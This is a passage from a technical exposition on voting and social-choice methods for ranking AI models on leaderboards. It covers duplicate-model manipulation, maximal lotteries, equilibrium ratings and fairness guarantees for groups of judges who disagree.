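To estimate the effect on Arena, Hays and colleagues took the site's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the true strengths and generated votes from the Bradley–Terry model. They then added one to five copies of each model in turn and recorded the best rank among them. On the Coding, Expert and Multi-turn leaderboards, which average fewer than 30 votes per pair, adding one copy raised the best rank of some models by about eight places on average. Further copies raised it further, but by less. The models that gained most had many rivals with nearly the same score. Models at the very top or bottom gained little, and gains on the main text leaderboard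 were much smaller because it has more votes.

The simulation gives each copy a full set of votes against every other model. A real site has a limited number of visitors, so copies would also take votes away from other models and make all the scores noisier.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called *You-Rank-We-Rank*. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models. The site fits the scores as usual, then lowers any score that is higher than the score of a model its developer ranked above it:

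$$\check\beta_j = \min\{\hat\beta_k : k = j \text{ or the developer of } j \text{ ranked } k \text{ above } j\}$$

If the developer had listed the higher-scoring of the two Cohere copies (1069) first, neither score would change. If it had listed the other first, both would get 1052. The developer can't know in advance which copy will score higher, so its best score is equally likely to be 1069 or 1052. On average, that is no better than entering one copy. The site doesn't have to identify copies, which could be impossible without access to the models' weights.

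The guarantee is approximate. For any tolerance, with enough models and enough votes per pair, no developer can do better than entering each distinct model once by more than that tolerance. This holds whatever rankings the developers submit. In the simulations, entering copies gained developers almost nothing on average, though a few models in the middle of the table rose by up to about two places.

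Correct rankings from developers also add information. Hays and colleagues prove that if every developer ranks its models correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error in any score. In their simulations, it brought the final order closer to the truth, often by dozens of swaps between neighbours, unless the developers' rankings were very inaccurate. However, the correction can only lower scores, which disadvantages developers with many similar models. If a developer has five equally good models, the one it ranks last gets the lowest of five noisy scores, which is about 1.2 standard errors too low on average.

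Developers may also have a reason to lie about which of their models is better. Suppose a company has a closed model slightly better than its open-weight one, and only the open-weight model has a chance of winning a leaderboard. If the company ranks them honestly, the open-weight model's score is capped at the closed model's, which might be low by bad luck. Applying the correction separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but two models can then appear in different orders on different leaderboards. Hays and colleagues also suggest applying the correction only where confidence intervals overlap, so that clear evidence from votes overrides the opinion of a developer who is mistaken.

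A more serious problem is that real arenas accept new models all the time. A developer could enter a copy, wait for its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until one scored high by chance. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this gap. An arena could narrow it by limiting how often a developer may add models or change its ranking.

The mechanism also corrects only for luck. In the running example, b and its copies have equal scores, so the correction changes nothing and a still overtakes b. Reducing the weight of similar opponents would fix that example, but developers could still enter several copies and benefit from the luckiest one.

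### Adding copies to real votes

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how copies of models affect rankings, using a public Arena dataset with 55 models and just over 100,000 votes. For each model, they looked for the existing model whose duplication would help it most, then added up to ten copies with the same results as the original. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were one to seven places, and models scoring just below a tight cluster were the easiest to move up.

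These figures are close to a worst case. The average model in the data took part in about 3,600 comparisons, so ten copies of it would add about 36,000 votes, over a third of the original total. Arena's text leaderboard has far more votes and about eight times as many models. If model a does 20 percentage points better than model b against some third model, adding ten copies of that third model to Arena would raise a by about three Elo points relative to b, by the arithmetic at the end of the previous section. That could matter near the top of the leaderboard, where gaps can be almost as small. Fleisig and colleagues did not test any live leaderboard, and they expect their results to apply best to smaller ones, such as those for code and search.

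Including or excluding one of the model families already in the data moved some of the other models by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced only part of this movement. Related models sometimes raised each other's rankings. For example, including the other Claude models moved Claude 3 Sonnet up two places.

As a defence, Fleisig and colleagues propose *harmonic weighting*, based on a version of the Borda count used in Nauru that gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. They first rank the models by their head-to-head records and then multiply the wins of the model in place $r$ by

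$$(1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

before fitting Bradley–Terry. Here $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1, not a strength.

| $\beta$ | Largest gain from copies | Average best gain | Kendall correlation with the usual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain to 8 places but slightly raises the average gain. A setting of 0.5 looks at least as good, since it reduces both and changes the original ranking less. If the weight applies to the winner of each vote, as their description suggests, either setting favours models that are already ahead. At 0.75, a win by the first-placed model over the tenth would count about three times as much as a win by the tenth over the first. This is a serious drawback for a method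 that only partly protects against duplicates.

### What should count as a clone

Tideman's definition of clones is too strict for most real data. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) found no perfect clones in 1,070 sets of votes from Scottish local elections, although parties often ran several candidates. Perfect clones did appear in 22 of 48 figure-skating competitions, but these had only seven to nine judges each. Delemazure therefore measures how close two candidates are to being clones, either by the share of voters who rank someone between them or by the average number of candidates ranked between them. In the Scottish data, 99.4% of the pairs with someone ranked between them by at most a fifth of voters came from the same party.

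The guarantees weaken as soon as clones are imperfect. Suppose 50 judges rank three models x, y, z, another 50 rank them z, y, x, and one ranks them x, z, y. Then y and z are perfect clones, and x and y are clones for all but one judge. If x wins and is removed, its near-clone y should win, but z beats y by 51 to 50. If y wins and is removed, its perfect clone z should win, but x beats z by the same margin. If z wins and is removed, y should win, but x beats y, again by the same margin. So no rule that follows the majority between two models can treat near-clones the same way as perfect clones.

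A weaker condition requires only that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the result. Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and the single transferable vote can all violate even this when there are four or more candidates, however close the clones are. But every Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies it when there is a Condorcet winner, because at least one of the near-clones is a loser and removing a loser doesn't change the Condorcet winner. Cycles in Arena's data seem weak, so this positive result is probably the more relevant one for a leaderboard with plenty of votes.

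Arena's judges don't rank all the models, so a site would have to use win rates to look for clones, and win rates can mislead. If half the judges rank three models x, z, y and the other half rank them y, z, x, every pair is tied. Models x and y then have identical win rates, although no judge ranks them next to each other. One might be excellent at code and the other at fiction, and dropping either would remove the favourite of half the judges.

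Votes on an exact copy are further evidence about the same model. For this reason, Procaccia and colleagues limit their robustness condition to data that match the population's win rates. If a site knows that two entries are identical, it should pool their votes. The two Cohere copies would get a single score of about 1060, with a standard error about 30% smaller, and the developer would not benefit from one copy scoring higher by chance.

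Pooling is a mistake when the versions differ in quality, as the two versions of Cohere's larger model probably did, because a user choosing between them would want to know about the difference. A site can instead keep separate scores but count each family of models as one opponent. In the running example, if results between the copies of b don't count, a's average would return to 0.60 and b's to 0.65 however many copies entered. The site would still have to decide which models belong together, but mistakes would matter less than with pooling. Wrongly grouping two unrelated models would slightly change the weights of two opponents among hundreds, whereas pooling their votes would give two different models the same score.

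## Rules that return a probability mixture of models

Ranked pairs and Schulze's method resist copies of a model, but they follow Condorcet's principle, so they violate reinforcement. A rule can avoid this conflict by returning a lottery, which gives each model a probability, instead of a single winner.

### Solving a cycle

A *maximal lottery* is a mixture that no model, and no other mixture, beats on average. Finding one means solving a game. Two players each pick a model without seeing the other's choice, and the first player's payoff is the margin of their model over the other player's. The second player loses whatever the first gains, so the game is zero-sum. If $p_i$ is the probability of picking model $i$, then $p$ is a maximal lottery when

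$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every model } j$$

A mixture $p$ that doesn't lose to any single model can't lose to any mixture of models either. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such $p$ exists.

If one model beats all the others, the best strategy is always to pick it. In the running example, a therefore gets probability 1, and in general the rule is Condorcet-consistent. Randomising matters when majorities form a cycle. Suppose a beats b by 0.2, b beats c by 0.6 and c beats a by 0.4. With 100 votes per pair, these are results of 60–40, 80–20 and 70–30. The mixture must not lose to any of the three models:

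- Against a: $0.4\,p_c - 0.2\,p_b \ge 0$
- Against b: $0.2\,p_a - 0.6\,p_c \ge 0$
- Against c: $0.6\,p_b - 0.4\,p_a \ge 0$

The second, first and third conditions, in that order, give the chain $p_a \ge 3p_c \ge 1.5p_b \ge p_a$. The chain starts and ends with $p_a$, so every step must be an equality, and the probabilities are 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for c. In any cycle of three models, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

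### Two axioms that single out one rule

Germain Kreweras proposed a version of this rule in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. The main argument for it is a theorem by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, which uses two axioms:

- *Population consistency*: if two groups of judges would both accept a certain lottery, the merged group accepts it too.
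- *Composition consistency*: adding clones of a model doesn't change the probabilities of the other models, and the clones divide the original's probability as the rule would if they were the only models.

In the cycle above, suppose b's developer adds a second version that does as well as b against a and c but narrowly loses to b. Then b keeps its probability of 1/3, and the new version gets probability 0.

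Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only lottery rule that satisfies both axioms, and that no rule that picks winners outright satisfies both. The theorem assumes that judges rank all the models and that the rule is anonymous, responds continuously to the votes and rarely allows more than one lottery. The original proof worked with proportions of judges. Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended the theorem to finite numbers of judges in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*.

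Neither axiom is enough alone. Picking a judge at random and choosing their favourite model satisfies population consistency but not composition consistency, whereas cubing the margins before solving the game satisfies only composition consistency. The theorem also requires infinitely many possible models, since Brandl and Brandt report that other rules can satisfy both axioms when the number is finite.

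Maximal lotteries satisfy population consistency because a mixture that doesn't lose to model $j$ in either of two groups also doesn't lose to $j$ when the groups' results are added together.

### How a lottery escapes the clash

Population consistency does not conflict with Condorcet consistency in the nine-judge example that showed a conflict for reinforcement. The preferences of the six judges in group 1 form a perfect cycle, so their only maximal lottery gives each model probability 1/3. The three judges in group 2 have a Condorcet winner, so their only maximal lottery gives probability 1 to that winner, model a. Because the groups have no maximal lottery in common, population consistency doesn't restrict the merged result, and the rule can give probability 1 to c, the merged group's Condorcet winner.

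If group 1's result were a three-way tie, a alone would be acceptable to group 1, and reinforcement would then force a to win the merged vote. Under the lottery, group 1 accepts an equal mixture of the three models but not a for certain, because c would beat a by 4 votes to 2.

The lottery version of the axiom is slightly weaker than reinforcement because it allows the merged group to accept additional lotteries. Brandl and colleagues point out that this happens when two groups have exactly opposite preferences, which cancel out and make every lottery acceptable. The two axioms agree when the merged group has only one maximal lottery.

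On an arena, the guarantee has a further condition, similar to the one for category leaderboards. Suppose the margins are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 in one month, as above, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in the next. Both months give the same lottery, but pooling their votes can give a different one. If nearly all the votes between a and b come from the first month, nearly all those between b and c from the second, and those between c and a equally from both, the pooled margins are about 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the probabilities become 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4.

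Using raw vote leads instead of margins would prevent this, but the result would then depend on how often each pair is shown. With ten times as many votes between a and b at the same win rate, c's probability would rise from 1/6 to 2/3.

### What a probability means

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, express the guarantee as a win rate, where a service that draws a model from the lottery for each request wins at least half the time on average against any fixed model. In the cycle, the mixture wins exactly 50% of the time against each of the three models. A service that always used b would win only 40% of the time against a.

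Brandl and colleagues consider randomisation easiest to accept when a group makes the same decision often, such as which song to play next. This condition holds for a company that answers thousands of requests a day but not for a customer who wants to sign one contract.

A model can get a high probability without being good. In the cycle, model a has the highest probability, one half, but Borda, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Minimax all put b first, and Kemeny and ranked pairs put a last. Model a gets this much because it is the only model that beats b, and without it a player could win by always picking b.

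The probability also doesn't measure confidence. A model that beats every rival by 51 votes to 49 gets probability 1, although those results are well within sampling error. Khalaf and colleagues treat the models with positive probability as a natural "top tier", but this tier can be very small. For their set of models, the LMArena votes put only Gemini 2.5 Pro in it. Arena's rank spreads are more useful for deciding whether the data are enough to tell two models apart.

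### The price of randomising

Maximal lotteries violate monotonicity. In the cycle, suppose 20 of the judges who preferred b to a now prefer a to b, which raises a's margin over b from 0.2 to 0.6. Although a gained votes, its probability falls by a quarter, to 0.375. The probability of b becomes 0.25, and that of c more than doubles, to 0.375, even though no votes involving c changed.

This happens because a now gains more whenever the other player picks b. The mixture needs more of c to hold a off, and that probability has to come from a and b. With the other two margins fixed,

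$$p_a = \frac{0.6}{1 + M_{ab}} \quad \text{when } M_{ab} > 0$$

When b leads a, b is the Condorcet winner and a gets probability 0. As soon as a takes the lead, its probability jumps to almost 0.6, and every further vote for a over b reduces it. A developer whose revenue depended on these probabilities would want a to beat b by as little as possible.

The jump also shows that the rule is sensitive to small changes in the mix of users. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with two groups. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, all by 0.6. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that model 3 beats model 1 by 0.6. If 51% of the users are English speakers, model 1 beats model 2 and narrowly beats model 3, so it gets probability 1. Model 3, which loses to both others, gets 0. If 49% are English speakers, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, the majorities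 form a cycle, and the probabilities are about 49.5% for model 1, 1% for model 2 and 49.5% for model 3.

The shift matters less to users than one might expect from these figures. In the second case, a service that kept using model 1 alone would still win 49.4% of comparisons with model 3. The guarantee changes smoothly even when the probabilities jump. But a public leaderboard that moved a model from 0% to 49.5% overnight would be hard to defend. With 100 votes per pair, a margin has a standard error of about 0.1, so chance alone could often cause such jumps among the leading models.

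Finally, a lottery does not provide a full ranking, because all models with zero probability are tied. When there is a Condorcet winner, every other model gets zero probability.

### Ranking by repeated lotteries

Lanctot and colleagues obtain a ranking by *iterated maximal lotteries*. They solve the game, remove every model that has positive probability, and repeat with the remaining models until none are left. If there are $L$ rounds, a model removed in round $k$ scores $L-k$ plus its probability in that round. In the running example, a scores 3, b scores 2 and c scores 1. If one ranking agrees with every majority, the method returns that ranking.

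"Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory" (2023) applied iterative maximal lotteries, which remove each round's winners and repeat the vote among the remaining models, to AgentBench. The benchmark tested 25 language models on eight tasks, such as operating a database and shopping online, and each task counted as a voter. GPT-4 came first, and the top six models each won a round outright. ChatGLM and text-bison-001 shared the next round with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.43. The model just above them, text-davinci-002, won an earlier round even though its overall AgentBench score was within 0.07 of text-bison-001's. With only eight voters, one or two tasks could decide which of two models wins the earlier round.

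The method and all eight other voting rules tested ranked Rainbow first among eight game-playing agents, based on results from 54 Atari games.

The iterated version keeps fewer of the guarantees. It orders models within a round by probability, so it also fails monotonicity. In the cycle, the extra votes for a over b move a from clear first place to a tie with c.

The protection against clones also covers only the first round. Suppose two weak models, d and e, join the original cycle. Model d loses to a and c by 0.6 but beats b by 0.2. Model e loses to a, b and c by 0.6 but beats d by 0.2. The first round removes a, b and c, and e then ranks above d. Now suppose a near-copy of b, which narrowly loses to b, is also added. The copy remains after the first round and forms a new cycle with d and e, in which d beats the copy by 0.2, the copy beats e by 0.6 and e beats d by 0.2. Model d now gets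 probability 0.6 and e gets 0.2, so adding the copy reverses their order.

### Letting a player choose the tasks

Three related methods use an equilibrium to calculate scores instead of publishing its probabilities. *Nash averaging* comes from Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. *Equilibrium ratings* come from Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, and *deviation ratings* from Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*. All three can add a player who chooses the task or prompt:

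| Method | Players | Aim of the player choosing tasks | A model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash averaging | One picks a model, one picks a task | A low score for the model | Its average score on the equilibrium's tasks |
| Equilibrium ratings | Two pick models, one picks a prompt | A clear difference between the models | What a player would gain by switching to it |
| Deviation ratings | Two pick models, one picks a task | A large gap between the models' scores | The same gain, at an equilibrium that makes such gains as small as possible |

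Nash averaging also has a version without tasks, which is close to a maximal lottery. It replaces each margin with the log-odds of winning and rates a model by its average payoff against the equilibrium mixture. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads probability most evenly. In the cycle above, all three models get a rating of zero.

In the running example, the equilibrium puts all its probability on a, so only results against a count. Models b and c each won 40% of their votes against a, so they tie, even though b beat c by 100 to 10. When there is a Condorcet winner, Nash averaging compares every model with the strongest one. The experiment with o3 as the baseline showed that the strongest model can be the least informative baseline.

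All three methods are meant to make duplicate tasks as harmless as duplicate models. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that an evaluator can then include every available task without worrying about duplicates. On Atari, they found that human players tied with the best agents of 2018.

Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging gives no weight to most tasks. In their Atari data, it used only four of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie for first place. When they added a human player and an agent that moved at random, it again used four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. On AgentBench, it used two of the eight tasks and put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the one task on which GPT-4 didn't come first. Under those weights, GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

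A task player that looks for the worst case suits some evaluations, such as testing whether a system can withstand an attacker who searches for its weakest point. Ordinary users don't choose requests to make a model fail, so a rating based on 4 games out of 54 is a poor guide for them.

Nash averaging also needs scores on a common scale. Lanctot and colleagues note that without rescaling, it would have put all its weight on the game Skiing, where scores run below −10,000. *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using only rankings. Each choice by the other players gives a ranking of a player's own options. A voting rule such as Borda then finds the best response by combining these rankings, weighted by how likely each choice is. However, the resulting games can be much harder to solve.

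### Three-player ratings

In the two methods from 2025, the task player selects for differences between models instead of low scores. Liu and colleagues tested their method on 17 language models and the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, then added prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly, many of them duplicates. Gemini's Elo rank fell sharply after 250 additions, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even after 500. The guarantee covers exact duplicates, while near-duplicates changed the ranking gradually.

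Gemini 1.5 Pro was itself the judge in this experiment, so its first place is weak evidence of its quality, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that a small subset of prompts that separate the leading models heavily influenced the ratings. Changing the task player's aim therefore doesn't remove the objection to Nash averaging.

Games with three players usually have several equilibria, which can imply different ratings. Liu and colleagues choose an equilibrium using a measure of spread that treats similar options as one. Marris and colleagues avoid this choice by finding a joint distribution over all the players' options that makes the largest gain from switching as small as possible. They fix the ratings this determines, then repeat the process for the remaining options. Several distributions may achieve this, but they all give the same ratings. Copying a model adds a condition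 identical to an existing one, so it doesn't change the ratings. In two-player zero-sum games, the method gives the same ratings as Nash averaging, apart from a constant.

GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place under deviation ratings on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Each had a different strength. Claude's, for example, was generating code, and Gemini's was summarising. Marris and colleagues think that ranking such specialists against each other requires further assumptions. A buyer who knows what a model is for can supply those assumptions and would learn more from the separate task scores than from the tie.

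Neither method works directly on an arena's votes, because both need results for every pair of models on every prompt, and an Arena visitor's prompt usually yields one comparison. Liu and colleagues collected eight AI verdicts for each of 136 pairs on each of 500 prompts, or 544,000 in total.

Researchers also disagree about whether copies of prompts should count. Liu and colleagues argue that an open platform needs protection against copies, since anyone can submit the same prompt many times. Lanctot and colleagues reply in effect that evaluators can't give important tasks more weight if the rating ignores copies. A site needs the identity checks described earlier to distinguish 40 people who type the same riddle, and so share an interest, from one developer who types it 40 times and should count once.

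### Smoother lotteries and lotteries for each prompt

Regularisation reduces the sudden jumps. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, subtract a penalty from each player's payoff. A common choice is

$$\Omega(p) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i c_i\,p_i$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of using model $i$ and $\lambda$ controls the smoothing. The first term is smallest when the probabilities are equal. With this penalty there is always exactly one equilibrium, and a small change in the margins can move it only a little.

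In the example with English and Spanish speakers, setting $\lambda = 0.3$ and ignoring costs gives model 1 a probability of 58.7% when English speakers are 51% of users and 57.1% when they are 49%. Without the penalty, this probability fell from 100% to 49.5%.

Smoothing weakens the guarantees that made lotteries attractive. At 51%, model 1 is the Condorcet winner but no longer gets probability 1, and model 3, which loses to both others, gets 37%. Copies also affect the result again. If two models are exactly tied, each gets 1/2, but adding a copy of one gives all three entries 1/3, raising the copied model's total to 2/3. Liu and colleagues designed their measure of spread to prevent this. Gemp and colleagues smooth differently, by randomly perturbing the mix of rankings before applying the voting rule, a method that doesn't require numerical payoffs.

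Ma and colleagues also let the lottery depend on the context, such as the prompt or the type of user. If majorities form a cycle because one model is best at code, another at fiction and a third at translation, a single lottery sends some coding requests to the model that is best at translation. Using a separate lottery for each kind of prompt can send all coding requests to the best coding model.

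Each logged prompt comes with votes on only a few of the models, so Ma and colleagues estimate the margins for any one context from similar prompts. They first predict the margins, then correct the predictions using the observed votes, weighted according to how likely the site was to show each comparison. They train a single model to produce the lottery for any context, using a method designed so that small errors in the predictions have little effect on the lottery. The method still requires the site to have some chance of showing every relevant comparison in every context, which may not be true of a site that mostly shows its leading models.

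## Representation of groups who disagree

A separate lottery for each kind of prompt helps only if the site's operators know which differences between judges matter. They can't learn this from comparison counts, which add up everyone's votes without recording who cast them.

The counts in the running example could come from the 110 judges described earlier, of whom 66 rank a first, 44 rank b first and none rank c first. They could also come from 56 judges who rank a > b > c, 34 who rank b > c > a, 10 who rank b > a > c and 10 who rank c > a > b. Model c would then be the favourite of one judge in eleven, although it comes last under every rule so far.

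### What pooled counts can't reveal

Haghtalab and colleagues give a sharper example, with six models and two populations:

| Population | Share of judges | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 60% | a b c d e f |
| | 40% | f e d c b a |
| Mixed | 10% each | a b c f d e; a c d f e b; a d e f b c; a d e f c b; a e b f d c; b c e f a d; b c e f d a; b e d f a c; c b d f e a; c d a f b e |

In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model wins every pair 60 to 40, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models a to f in both. The top three include every judge's favourite in the mixed population, but 40% of judges in the split population rank those three models at the bottom.

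A rule that uses only the counts must return the same result for both populations. In this example, that result need not be bad for either, since a top three of a, b and f contains everyone's favourite in the split population and the favourites of 80% of the mixed one.

A simpler case proves that no rule based on pooled counts can guarantee a place for the favourite of even half the judges. Suppose every pair of models is tied, and a site has to choose ten models from a longer list. Let x be any model it leaves out. The ties are consistent with half the judges ranking the models in some order that starts with x, and the other half ranking them in exactly the reverse order. Half the judges then prefer x to all ten chosen models, although a list containing the first model from each order would have included every judge's favourite. Choosing a different ten wouldn't help, because the same argument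 applies to any model left out.

The counts do limit the share of judges who can rank a model first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this share can't exceed the model's lowest win rate against any rival, because judges who rank a model first vote for it every time. In the running example the limits are 60% for a, 40% for b and 9% for c. The paper proposes a lottery with probabilities proportional to these limits, here 55%, 37% and 8%. Each model's probability is then at least 92% of its share of first choices.

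The guarantee is good only relative to the strict limits on what such rules can achieve. Kim and colleagues prove that with $m$ models, no rule based on pooled counts can always give every model more than $2/m$ of its share, which is under half a percent for 427 models. They also prove that any proportional guarantee conflicts with Condorcet consistency. In the running example, Condorcet consistency gives model a probability 1, so model b gets probability 0 even though it is some judges' favourite.

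### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a weaker condition from the theory of committee elections. A list $W$ of $k$ models is *locally stable* if, for every model $x$ outside it,

$$\Pr[\text{a judge prefers } x \text{ to every model in } W] \le \frac{1}{k}$$

A ranking is locally stable if its top $k$ models meet this condition for every $k$. If the share never exceeds $\gamma/k$, the list or ranking is stable up to a factor of $\gamma$.

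In the split population, the Bradley–Terry ranking passes the local stability test for the top one and top two models. It fails for the top three because 40% of judges prefer f to all of a, b and c, which exceeds the 33% limit. The ranking a, b, f, c, d, e passes at every length in both populations. In the three-model example, a, b, c and b, a, c both pass, so local stability doesn't determine which should come first.

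Local stability conflicts with pairwise majority consistency, which requires ranking the models in order from a to f in the split population. Any stable top three must contain f, even though f loses to every other model and 60% of judges like it least. Including f makes sense if readers treat the top three as a list of models to try, but it is misleading if they take third place to mean third-best for a typical person.

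Some populations have no stable list. Suppose three equal groups each like only their own three models, and within each group the preferences form a cycle like Ana, Bob and Carla's. A top five can't include two models from every group, so some group has at most one. At least two thirds of that group prefer the same missing model to everything on the list, and they make up at least 22% of all judges, above the limit of 20%. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019) gives a similar example with six candidates. *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019) proves that a list stable up to a factor of 32 always exists, even under a more general definition.

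Haghtalab and colleagues adapt the method behind that proof to judges who answer a limited number of comparisons. To choose $k$ models, it works in rounds:

1. Find a lottery over lists of $k/2$ models that is nearly stable on average, so that for any outside model, at most about $2/k$ of judges prefer it to a list drawn from the lottery.
2. Pick one of those lists that satisfies at least three quarters of the judges. A list satisfies a judge if its best model, in that judge's view, is at least as good as the best in a randomly drawn list at least a quarter of the time.
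3. Set the satisfied judges aside and repeat with the others, halving the length of the list each time.

The final list combines the lists from all the rounds. For any model outside the list, the judges satisfied in the first round who prefer it to the list make up at most $8/k$ of the population. Each later round has at most a quarter as many judges and half as many places, so its bound is half the previous one. These bounds add up to $8/k + 4/k + 2/k + \dots = 16/k$, plus a small allowance for sampling error. A full ranking places lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models one after another, which raises the factor from 16 to 64.

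These guarantees are too weak to matter for the top of a leaderboard. With a factor of 64, all judges could still prefer a lower-ranked model to the top 64, and 64% could prefer one to the top 100. The case for the method therefore depends on simulations.

It also needs many comparisons from each judge. In one run that chose five models out of 20, it used 18,540 simulated judges, with a median of 38 comparisons each. Efficient sorting can find a judge's complete ranking of 20 models in about 62 comparisons, so the saving is modest at this size, though it would be large for hundreds of models. A variant that adds one model at a time needed a median of only five comparisons to rank all 20, which is still more than the average early Arena visitor made, but it has no comparable guarantee. Both versions must also choose each judge's next pair based on earlier answers, so they can't run on votes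 already collected.

### The simulation on Arena data

Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models from a public Arena dataset and treated each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group of judges. Each simulated judge held a random variation on the Bradley–Terry ranking for their category. When the variation was small, the top four and the top five of the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability. With moderate variation only the top five did, and with large variation no list did. Both of their own ranking methods satisfied it at every list length.

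The published rankings suggest that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the violation. It came first in two categories that contain 30% of the judges, but sixth overall. If nearly all of those judges preferred it to the top five, they exceeded the limit of 20%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro itself ranked first, so they probably lost very little from the preview's exclusion. Local stability counts how many judges prefer an outside model, but not how strongly, so leaving out a near-copy can count as much as leaving out a specialist.

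The simulation also assigns each judge to one category. Real people do several kinds of task, such as writing code and emails, so the lack of a specialist model may serve many people slightly worse instead of leaving one group without a suitable model.

### Robust lotteries

If a site knows which group each judge belongs to, it can protect groups without asking anyone for dozens of comparisons. Khalaf and colleagues propose a *robust lottery*, which maximises the worst result over a range of possible mixes of groups. Let $M^g_{ij}$ be the margin of $i$ over $j$ within group $g$, and $w_g$ the group's share of the population. The lottery solves

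$$\max_p \; \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; \min_j \; \sum_g w_g \sum_i p_i M^g_{ij}$$

The set $\mathcal{W}$ contains every mix of groups produced by moving at most a share $\rho$ of the population between them. With $\rho = 0$, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery on the groups' margins, weighted by size. With $\rho = 1$, any group could be the whole population, so only the worst-off group counts.

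In the earlier example of English and Spanish speakers, a service that always uses model 1 wins only 20% of comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers. With $\rho = 1$, the robust lottery chooses model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. This lottery wins at least 40% of the time against any model in either group, and no other lottery guarantees as much. Its probabilities are also the same whether English speakers are 51% or 49% of users, whereas the ordinary lottery's probabilities change abruptly between the two.

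Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea on 37,109 Arena votes covering 23 models, grouping judges by the language of their prompts (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery with $\rho = 1$ spread its probability over that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Raising $\rho$ improved the win rate on held-out votes for the worst-off groups and modestly lowered it for the best-off. The lottery also generalised better, with the gap between its win rates on training and held-out votes falling from about six percentage points to two.

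How far to raise $\rho$ is mostly a question of fairness. Chinese prompts supplied 7% of these votes and English prompts 71%, yet with $\rho = 1$ the interests of Chinese-speaking judges override everyone else's whenever they are the worst-off group. Khalaf and colleagues also give a formula for the value of $\rho$ that covers sampling error in the groups' shares. For four groups and this many votes, that value is only about 0.025 at 95% confidence. A much larger $\rho$ needs another justification, such as an expected change in who uses the service or a belief that small groups deserve extra protection.

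### Which axioms survive

Robust lotteries satisfy a version of Condorcet consistency. A model gets probability 1 if it never loses to any rival under any mix in $\mathcal{W}$ and beats each rival under at least one of those mixes. Winning the pooled vote is no longer enough to guarantee probability 1. For example, when English speakers are 51% of users, model 1 is the Condorcet winner, but its probability stays at 2/3.

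They also keep a strong form of independence of clones. Suppose a developer adds a model that does no better than one of its existing models against any opponent in any group. The two models' total probability then equals what the original could have had alone, and the other models' probabilities don't change. This applies to weaker, older versions as well as exact copies.

Population consistency fails in a counterexample from Khalaf and colleagues, which amounts to three models, x, y and z, and three groups. Everyone in group A ranks the models z, y, x, and everyone in group B ranks them y, z, x. Group C unanimously prefers x to z and is evenly split on the other pairs. One site has judges from A and B in unknown proportions, and another has judges from A and C. At both sites, an equal mixture of y and z is a best lottery, with a guaranteed win rate of 25%. Merging the sites in equal parts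 still allows group A to make up the whole population but limits B and C to at most half each, so shifting probability towards z, group A's favourite, improves the guarantee. Giving y a probability of 1/3 and z a probability of 2/3 raises it to 33%.

Khalaf and colleagues conclude that population consistency is the wrong requirement for a worst-case rule, because merging populations can change which mix is the worst case. They instead prove that if one lottery is best for both populations, the best guarantee after the merger is at least the weighted average of the two separate guarantees.

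Their reason is sound but limited. In the counterexample, the old lottery still guarantees 25%, and the rule drops it only because a better one has become available. A related property also still holds. If a lottery is best for each of two populations, it is also best when an evaluator doesn't know which of them a service will face. But population consistency is one of the two axioms that single out maximal lotteries. Anyone who prefers robust lotteries has to defend the protection of worst-off groups on its own merits. They would also have to explain to the public why two regions with the same lottery got a different one when the site combined them.

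### How much groups really disagree

Khalaf and colleagues report *preference reversal* rates of 42–47% for the five most disputed pairs of models in their Arena data. These rates match the chance that two random votes on a pair come from languages whose majorities prefer different models. The rates are close to the maximum of 50% for two opposing sides, but they don't depend on how large the majorities are.

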